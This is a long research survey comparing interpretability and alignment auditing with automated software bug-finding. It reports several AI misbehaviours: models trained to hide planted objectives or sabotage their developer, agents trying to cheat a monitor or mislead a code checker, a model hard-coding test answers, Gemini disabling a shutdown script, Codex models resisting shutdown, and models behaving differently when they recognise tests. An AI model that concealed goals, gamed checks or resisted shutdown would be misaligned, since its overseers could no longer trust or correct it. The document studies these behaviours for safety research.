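Another approach is to train a network to be easier to understand. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other component was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

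The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. At the end of the quoted text, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. This is nearly a full account of how the model does the task.

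A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. In this case, understanding the mechanism led directly to an input that caused a failure, which is what the bug-finding contests required.

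Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for three of the 20 tasks by hand, spending about a day on each. Some were much less tidy than the one for quotation marks. The account of bracket counting focuses on six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and leaves out other components with another 1,217 connections. The results don't show how much of the models' behaviour outside these tasks anyone could explain.

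Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to train a leading model this way. They trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer, but describe those results as preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the method to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have explanations that pass its tests, but that the same isn't true of ordinary models. This is good evidence that sparsity helps, but not that the method would work on the models people use.

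### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights of an ordinary trained model into simpler pieces. In Bushnaq and colleagues' version, each piece responds to one pattern in the incoming activity and adds one pattern to the output. The pieces, together with a small correction, must add up to the original weights. A second network estimates which pieces matter at each token, and training reduces the number that do.

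The method also requires that the pieces marked as unimportant can be removed in any combination. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test might count both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so this method counts both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million were in the matrices they divided. They found 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. To measure how much of the model these pieces explained, they ran it with different sets of them and without the small correction. The loss below measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The last column gives the share of training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

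| What the model used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| The important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is the best measure of the short explanation because it leaves out everything the method marked as unimportant. By that measure, a few hundred pieces per token keep much of the model's basic skill but lose most of what it learned later in training. The result still compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, which came from replacing a single layer, but the two models differ too much to compare closely.

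The pieces seem to reflect something real in the network. When the researchers allowed the method up to eight times as many pieces, the number it used hardly changed, whereas the number of features in rival methods grew with the space available. The researchers also used their understanding of certain pieces to manually edit how the model predicted words about emotion.

But the account isn't yet reliable. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces, a short search changed the model's output moderately and a longer one changed it completely. They note that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but the result shows that the list of important pieces omits some that matter when removed in certain combinations. The automatic labels also had errors, and didn't show that two pieces responded mainly to a token's position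 near the start of the text.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that no outside group has audited the method, and that the model was roughly 10 to 1,000 times smaller than Google's Gemma 2 models, which have public sets of autoencoders. Researchers have since tried to reduce the work by explaining less. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a version that recovers only the pieces a model uses on a chosen set of data, which takes substantially less computing. Gao and colleagues propose something similar for sparse models. They consider understanding a leading model on everything it was trained on too expensive to be practical, and suggest concentrating on a narrow but important behaviour such as deception.

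## Answering one question about a neural network automatically

In targeted analysis, researchers start from a question about a network, such as why it gave a particular answer or whether training left it with a hidden goal, and study only what bears on that question. This should take far less work than describing every component. But the explanations are harder to check than bugs, which a referee can confirm by running the program on an input that crashes it. The most informative tests therefore use models in which researchers planted a behaviour, so that they knew what there was to find.

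### Tracing a single answer

An attribution graph traces how a model gets from one prompt to one output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

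The researchers build a graph in four steps:

1. They train a replacement for part of the model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, describes it as a more interpretable substitute for the layers of neurons. It has 30 million features, which are easier to label than neurons.
2. The replacement is never exact, so for each prompt they add corrections that make up the difference. They also copy the model's attention without trying to explain it.
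3. They calculate how strongly the active features influence one another and the output, and discard those that contribute little.
4. They group features with related meanings by hand, such as several that concern Texas.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A direct link also runs from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

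The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, taken from a version of the prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer. Neurons that Huang and colleagues chose by label mostly did no better than random ones on a similar test.

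A graph can also show that a model's written reasoning is misleading. In one problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. The graph indicated that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and giving 0.8 as the cosine. The graph didn't show why the model relied on the suggestion, because the method doesn't explain attention.

The researchers estimate that they got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They warn that a safety audit using the method could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

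### Agents that run experiments

Computing an attribution graph is automatic, but people still have to choose the prompt, group the features and design the follow-up experiments. MAIA, an agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, automated more of this work for image networks.

*AnyBottle* (2026), which reuses MAIA to label visual concepts, lists the agent's tools, which retrieve the real images that activate a component most, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones, and measure how strongly the component responds to any of them. MAIA writes a small experiment as Python code, looks at the results and revises its hypothesis, repeating this until it is confident or has completed 25 rounds. It then returns a description and a short label.

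Suppose the images that most activate a neuron all show dogs on grass. The neuron might respond to dogs, to grass or only to the two together. An agent can replace the grass with carpet in one copy of an image, remove the dog from another, and see whether each change lowers the activation. In OpenAI's neuron study, GPT-4 had to base its description on a fixed set of passages, so it couldn't run such a test.

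*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a successor to MAIA that looks for visual attributes a model relies on. SAIA has much the same tools but uses a newer language model. It can also reuse results from earlier experiments, whereas MAIA originally had to write each experiment as a separate function.

An agent's experiments can rule out a wrong label, but in an ordinary network nobody has a list of the right ones.

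### Trojans in image networks

A trojan is a behaviour that someone has trained into a network so that a particular trigger sets it off. For example, a network might label any photograph containing a certain small patch as a goldfish, but classify other photographs correctly.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) created a benchmark with 12 trojans in a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Some responded to a patch added to the image, others to an artistic style applied to the whole image, and others to an ordinary object that happened to appear in it.

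*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that asked for new tools to help people find trojans in networks of this kind. Crowdworkers judged the tools by using them to try to identify the trojans. The entries set a new record on the earlier benchmark, but Casper and colleagues conclude that helping people to diagnose trojans reliably is still difficult. The contest provides no comparison with agents that only chat, because it tested tools for human investigators and an image classifier can't hold a conversation.

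According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST ran 27 tasks between 2020 and 2024 on detecting trojans and removing their effects, covering 18 types of model. In a 2025 contest, entrants instead had to identify the triggers hidden in forecasting models. Finding a trigger is more informative than just detecting a trojan, because anyone with the model can test the trigger.

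### The auditing game

Language models can have hidden behaviours that are harder to describe than a patch in a photograph. In an auditing game, one team trains such a behaviour into a model, and others try to discover it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, with four human teams as auditors, and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

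The hidden objective was to exploit reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. If a reward model gives higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, a language model can score well by adding chocolate to everything. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, explain how to produce a model with this objective:

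1. Train it on invented documents that describe about 50 biases of reward models, supposedly discovered at the University of Oxford.
2. Train it to exploit most of these biases, but leave out five.
3. Train it not to reveal what it is doing.

The five omitted biases test whether the model has learned a general objective or just a list of habits. One was a supposed preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the task. Nobody had trained the original model to write such rhymes, but Lindsey and colleagues found it wrote them about 85% of the time. This suggests it had learned to exploit whatever biases it had read about.

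Three of the four teams discovered the objective that the organisers had planted. Because the organisers already knew the objective, they could check the teams' answers against it.

Auditors could learn something about the objective without looking inside the model. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of the conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed information about the biases. When they had it continue a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the samples did. Both methods also worked on the replica, but they revealed almost nothing after Sheshadri and colleagues trained it to conceal the objective.

 

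Looking inside the models was more productive. In the original, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one when they presented the same questions as plain text. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In the replica, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that activates wherever the model exploits a bias, such as when it recommends a film for no reason.

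Both groups already knew the objective, so neither result shows that an auditor would have found it this way. Before the extra training, the replica's feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor could easily have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped.

### Agents as auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can run an agent on the same game repeatedly, from scratch each time, and measure how often it succeeds and which tools help.

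Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an investigator agent that played the same game as the four teams. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

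If each agent independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four agents would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. With many agents in the pool, a rate of 42% suggests that they made some of the same mistakes or that correct findings got lost when the results were combined.

Anthropic reports that interpretability and searching the training data were key to winning. Searching the data was particularly direct because the invented documents described the biases outright. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on other models.

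Another agent received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A different agent held hundreds of conversations with a model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but an agent seems to do much better when someone tells it which behaviour to look for.

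### AuditBench

One game can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

They made four versions of each, 56 models in all. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. Within each pair, one model had weaker training against disclosing the behaviour and the other had stronger training, which explicitly penalised answers that revealed it.

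The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After each investigation, it could make ten guesses. An LLM with access to the right answer then judged whether any guess matched it. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs.

The table shows the average success rate when the agent had ordinary chat and one additional tool. Only the last tool looks inside the model.

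| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an agent that holds probing conversations | 30.9% |
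| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The techniques helped only when another model supplied varied prompts for them. On its own, the agent never tried continuing plain text in two-thirds of the runs where it could have, and it tended to force opening words that the model under study would probably have produced anyway.

Tools that used the model's internals did worse than the best tools that didn't. On the models trained on documents with the weaker protection, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger protection, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. The most useful internal tools were activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in words, and a form of steering that pushed the model towards admitting its behaviour.

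One case shows how an internal tool can help. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs on one such model. With an autoencoder, it found features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy as a result, and identified the behaviour in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the tools that don't examine the model's internals.

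In another case, the agent had the evidence but didn't use it well. A model hard-coded the expected test answers into its programs instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that interpretability was key. The difference may be partly due to the autoencoders. In the original auditing game, researchers used an autoencoder trained on the model's own data, including the invented documents, whereas AuditBench used one made for the ordinary version of Llama. The investigator also matters, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the same tools.

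Plain-text continuation may not work as well on real models, either. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker protection, probably because it reproduced something like the training documents. Those documents described the model's unwanted behaviour, and training doesn't normally include such descriptions. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger protection, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average rate was 22.2%.

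Some questions may require looking inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate set of auditing games on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. In those games, access to the models' outputs alone wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models. They also cite Minder and colleagues, whose agent compared a model's activations before and after additional training and identified the subject of that training more accurately than agents that only used prompts. The same work suggests that planted behaviours leave unusually clear traces, so natural ones may be harder to find.

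### Testing an audit before release

Anthropic also audits its models before releasing them, and used two of its agents in the audit of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so the results don't show how many an audit missed.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a pre-deployment audit on models whose behaviour they knew. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

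Including harmless models matters, because an auditor who flagged everything would also catch every saboteur. But two are too few to show that false alarms are rare. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs were also easier to detect than the targets in AuditBench, since nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

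### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Once researchers have identified an unwanted behaviour, they can ask agents to remove it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had already explored using language models for research on supervising systems smarter than people. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a more measurable task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten common failures and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduced them in small open models.

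For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote the code. Another model then checked that the code followed the rules. Training took about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents shared their results, so each could build on the others' methods.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. If a model's score starts at b and rises to s, where 1 is perfect, the method has closed this share of the gap:

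(s − b) / (1 − b)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closed all of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score 0 rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

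| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it has represented as false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine the content | 60% |
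| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information inappropriately | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

A method could score highly by suppressing the symptoms the benchmarks measured, much as some patches stopped one crash without fixing the bug. Chen and colleagues therefore hid another benchmark from the agents. On that benchmark, the top method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. The selected methods also did better in almost all of Petri's probing conversations. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

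The agents' methods also beat the ideas of 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. The comparison was unequal because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

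A monitoring system identified 39 cases of agents trying to cheat among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the model that checked their code. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed others.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent had been optimising its Petri results, this doesn't show that the two models were similarly safe in general.

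The agents mostly changed how they trained a model and then measured its behaviour, which doesn't require understanding how the model works internally. Jailbreaks were a partial exception, since some methods edited an internal direction that earlier research had linked to refusing requests. In every case, people had already named the failure and supplied ways to measure it. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and suggest training a model to forecast such failures from those of earlier systems.

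## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In both DARPA contests, machines found and repaired particular bugs, but none produced a complete account of a program. One could argue that automated interpretability will likewise do well on narrow questions about a network and badly at describing all of it. Nobody seems to have published this argument about either contest, so the comparison has not faced published criticism.

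The closest comparison is Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), notes on a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. Nanda had assumed that reverse engineers try to turn a whole binary back into source code, and was surprised to learn that this is "rarely the goal". One of Yona's examples is a person who wants to use Photoshop without a valid serial number. A wrong number makes a warning window appear, and the program can open a window only by calling a known operating system function. The analyst sets the program to pause at every such call, enters a wrong number and sees where it stops. The chain of functions that led to that call includes the one that checked the number, so the analyst can find it without reading the rest of Photoshop.

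### What the contests rewarded

Yona's account is evidence that experts prefer targeted work. The contests can't show that complete descriptions of programs are infeasible, because DARPA never asked for them. A team that spent its time fully describing each program would have lost to teams that didn't, so the lack of such descriptions may reflect the scoring rules rather than the difficulty of the task.

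People have produced complete accounts, of a kind, of some programs. The seL4 proof was finished seven years before the Cyber Grand Challenge final, and two researchers using AI agents verified xv6 within about a year of the AIxCC final.

The contests show that a machine can succeed at a specific task without full understanding. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 challenge sets without working out the cause of any bug. The contests did not attempt complete analysis, so evidence that it is harder has to come from work that did. *Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation* reports an attempt to decompile C programs and compile the results again. This worked for up to 79% of individual functions but only 1.7% of whole programs.

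A program fails if any one of its functions fails, so a high success rate per function can still mean a very low one for the program. If each function succeeded 79% of the time, independently of the others, a program with 17 functions would succeed about 1.8% of the time (0.79¹⁷). The researchers avoided this problem by decompiling only the few functions that probably contained the fault. On binaries from the Cyber Grand Challenge, repair tools that worked this way did as well as tools that had the full source code, and sometimes better.

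The same arithmetic applies to a network only if the account of it has to be right everywhere. An investigator can get a useful lead from a list of feature labels even if a fifth of them are wrong, but a proof that relied on those labels would fail.

### Checking a finding

A crash needs no expert to confirm it. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of bug-finding by LLMs, therefore counts every distinct crash a model triggers through a harness, including crashes from bugs that the benchmark's makers didn't have in mind. Nobody can score an audit of a language model this way. The organisers of an auditing game can give credit for finding the aim they planted, but they have no independent way to check other claims about what the model is trying to do.

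A machine can make many wrong guesses without harm if a quick and reliable check can rule them out. Suppose a search produces 1,000 suspected faults, of which ten are real. If running the program settles each case, only the ten real faults remain. A reviewer who judges each suspected fault correctly 95% of the time would accept nine or ten real faults and about 50 false ones, so roughly five out of six accepted findings would be wrong.

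Some claims about networks can be checked nearly as well as a crash confirms a software bug. Anyone with the model can try a trojan's trigger or a jailbreak prompt. Claims about a model's aims are much harder to check, as an investigation by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind shows. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

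The log was proof that the model had disabled the script, but not that it did so to preserve itself. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, which is good evidence that this model had been confused. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, and Nanda and colleagues couldn't examine those models to find out why.

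One argument for reverse engineering networks is that an explanation may be hard to find but easy to recognise, just as a proof of vulnerability (PoV) is. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering* notes that this argument probably assumes people will reliably recognise a good interpretation, which nobody can verify.

The shutdown case also shows how hard it is to judge behavior without a specification. Whether Gemini should have disabled the script depended on which of two instructions took priority, and the original prompt left this unclear. In the bug contests, DARPA could use faults that count as errors in almost any program, such as writing outside a buffer. The comparison with bug-finding holds best for failures that developers can define beforehand, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document.

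### Planted faults and hints

Both fields use planted faults to measure how much a search misses. In software, the competing systems also found faults that nobody had planted, including 25 in the AIxCC final, and could confirm each one by running the program. Auditors of language models have much less evidence of this kind.

Nanda and colleagues think hidden-aim games are a good test of understanding but doubt how far the results carry over to real models. In Anthropic's game, the auditors' data set included the documents used to plant the aim, so some winning methods amounted to "fancy semantic search". Nanda and colleagues also warn that researchers who explore purpose-made models may study oddities that don't occur elsewhere.

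The two fields differ more in the hints available about where to look. In a delta scan, an AIxCC system received the lines of source code that had changed. The closest equivalent for a network is a comparison with a similar model that lacks the fault. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti et al., 2025) turns this comparison into a game. One team trains two models, one only on harmless data and the other partly on data containing a harmful behaviour. The two perform almost identically on harmless inputs, and a second team has to identify the compromised one. But while an LLM can read a changed line of C and see what it does, additional training can shift millions of weights slightly, and a reader can't tell what any single shift does.

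Knowing what kind of fault to look for helps in both fields. Nanda and colleagues concluded that researchers who know what they want to study do better to build a data set for it than to use a sparse autoencoder. They had predicted that detectors built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary detectors, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that track whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

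The bug contests involved little discovery of what to look for, because the sanitizers defined in advance which failures counted. The contests are therefore weak evidence against broad methods such as listing a network's features, which may be most valuable when nobody knows what question to ask.

### When a search finds nothing

In both fields, failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that none exists. A language model can also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem the contest systems didn't face. When Anthropic ran its existing tests for harmful behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such behaviour fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in them.

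Anthropic's researchers responded by steering the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its activations or subtracting one. They derived a pattern for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Nanda and colleagues point out that the pattern might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the failures, though they doubt that it did. Either way, the original 0% was not enough to conclude that the misbehaviour was absent.

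The statistical estimates used in fuzzing assume that a program will treat later inputs as it treated the tested ones. An input that overflows a buffer in Wireshark does so whether or not a fuzzer supplied it. But a model that recognises tests can behave differently during them, as some malicious software does when an analyst examines it. This breaks the assumption, so running more of the same tests would not help.

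In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, observes that people can discover a jailbreak only by trying prompts. He hopes that interpretability can do better, and suggests that looking inside a model might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically, which is a claim about every input.

A commenter on Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why such claims are hard to establish. To answer a question about a model with certainty, one must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, so a firm "no" to even a narrow question involves the whole network. The commenter adds that weaker, approximate arguments also have problems, partly because of self-repair. When researchers disable one component, others may take over its function, which can make an important component look unimportant.

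Program analysis offers a partial solution to this. Astrée's results on flight-control code show that a claim about all inputs can do without a full explanation when the property is narrow and crude limits on each variable are enough. In Gross and colleagues' tiny transformers, though, combining crude limits on different parts could make the guarantee almost worthless. The comparison with software therefore gives less reason for optimism about claims of absence in networks than it first appears to.

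### Repair

In both fields, it is easier to check that a repair has removed the symptom than that it has removed the cause. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) points out that this favours attackers, who can use machines to find more bugs while defenders wait for people to review the repairs.

Developers can change a network without locating the fault, by training it on new examples or by steering it. This makes a repair easier to produce, but its effects are harder to contain. A one-line patch leaves the code of a program's other functions unchanged, though it can still break them. Additional training can change how a model responds to prompts unrelated to the original problem. Gao compares such unexplained fixes to changing a program's settings until it works again, which gives no warning of when the program will stop working.

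### What an analyst has to work with

Researchers can read and change every activation in a network, much as they can read and change a program's memory with a debugger. A bigger advantage of working with networks is that most of their calculations vary smoothly, so a researcher can calculate how a slight change in any activation would affect the output. Changing one byte of a program's memory, by contrast, may do nothing or crash the program.

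This advantage shrinks when a model works through a long task, because the model chooses its words partly at random, calls outside tools and reacts to the results. The calculation can't pass through a random choice in the usual way. Nanda and colleagues list this among the reasons complete reverse engineering now looks further away.

Software also has regularities that help an analyst. Yona's example is floating-point multiplication, which is rare in most code. A block full of it, called by functions that load images, is probably decompressing a picture. Yona also tries to imagine how a programmer would have written the code, which doesn't work for the inside of a network because no programmer designed it.

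Magin, who works on automated reverse engineering, thinks Nanda's notes understate how much reverse engineering depends on tools built up over decades. Before a person looks at a large binary, the software may spend hours mapping how control and data move through it. It can then replace a familiar group of instructions with a single label, such as "copy a string". Compilers make this easier because they typically keep one copy of a function and call it from many places. Magin expects that networks mostly won't share a single copy in this way, so analysts might have to recognise the same operation again wherever it occurs.

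Interpretability researchers don't yet agree on what to label. Neither neurons nor autoencoder features are reliably interpretable, so *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) suggests that researchers may have to rethink the basic units, or else question and edit models in ordinary language. Lists of features are also far from complete. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the list would cover about 3% of the concepts.

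### The ambitious and pragmatic positions

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of revealing many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected this to be possible within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal that it could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Such a check-up would screen broadly for problems but would not establish that a model had no faults.

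A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that more than a decade of work had produced almost nothing of lasting use. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components involved in one task. The components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

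Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind could preserve all the unusual cases, where the risks often are. They recommend studying patterns spread across many neurons that track broad properties such as honesty, much as meteorologists study weather without following each molecule.

The argument about size applies to explanations that a person has to grasp. With the xv6 proof, people only had to understand the statement it proved. An account of a network could in principle take the same form, but someone would first have to write down what to prove. On the track record, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that interpretability has led to practical improvements, including better network designs for images and text. These improvements answer the criticism that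 the field has produced nothing, but they don't help show that a model is safe.

Nanda once hoped to reverse engineer models completely, but said in an interview recorded in July 2025 that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" (quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). Nanda also saw no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarises the remaining hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

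By December, Nanda's team had reorganised its research around this view. It now looks for tasks with a measurable result that stand in for a real safety goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether the work is productive. The change came partly from the team's work on autoencoders in 2024, when it reduced their reconstruction error but couldn't tell how useful the reduction was. Nanda and colleagues call complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and don't ask others to abandon it.

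Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse transformers, published the case for full understanding in the same week, giving two main reasons. The first is that different explanations, such as scheming and confusion, can predict the same behaviour, and seeing the mechanism can show which one is right. The second is that future models will differ from current ones, and developers who know why a safeguard works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

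Gao's evidence is that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a small language model. That is over 1,500 channels in all. In the sparse models, about six channels and neurons are enough to explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao concedes that the sparse models were new and built to be readable, and that parts chosen at random are much harder to interpret than the published circuits. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers can devise. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of progress left to measure, and accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

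Critics of the pragmatic position raise further objections. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what the position offers in place of a guarantee that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work, then compete on tasks against methods that avoid it. The research that continues may be whatever scored well, even if it explained nothing. Nanda and colleagues' partial answer is that a task can test understanding directly, for example by requiring a researcher to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

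The two camps disagree less than their names suggest. The reply to Gao's essay supports most of the ambitious projects and objects mainly to the stated goal, while *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side has part of the answer. None of the main authors seems to have announced a change of view in 2026.

The bug contests support Nanda and colleagues' claim that partial understanding can produce useful results. They have little bearing on Gao's second reason, because a CRS worked on programs that didn't change and nobody scored its patches on later versions. They also don't settle which approach deserves more money, since no team in either contest tried the ambitious approach.

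### What different decisions require

How much these disagreements matter depends on the decision that someone has to make.

| Decision | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
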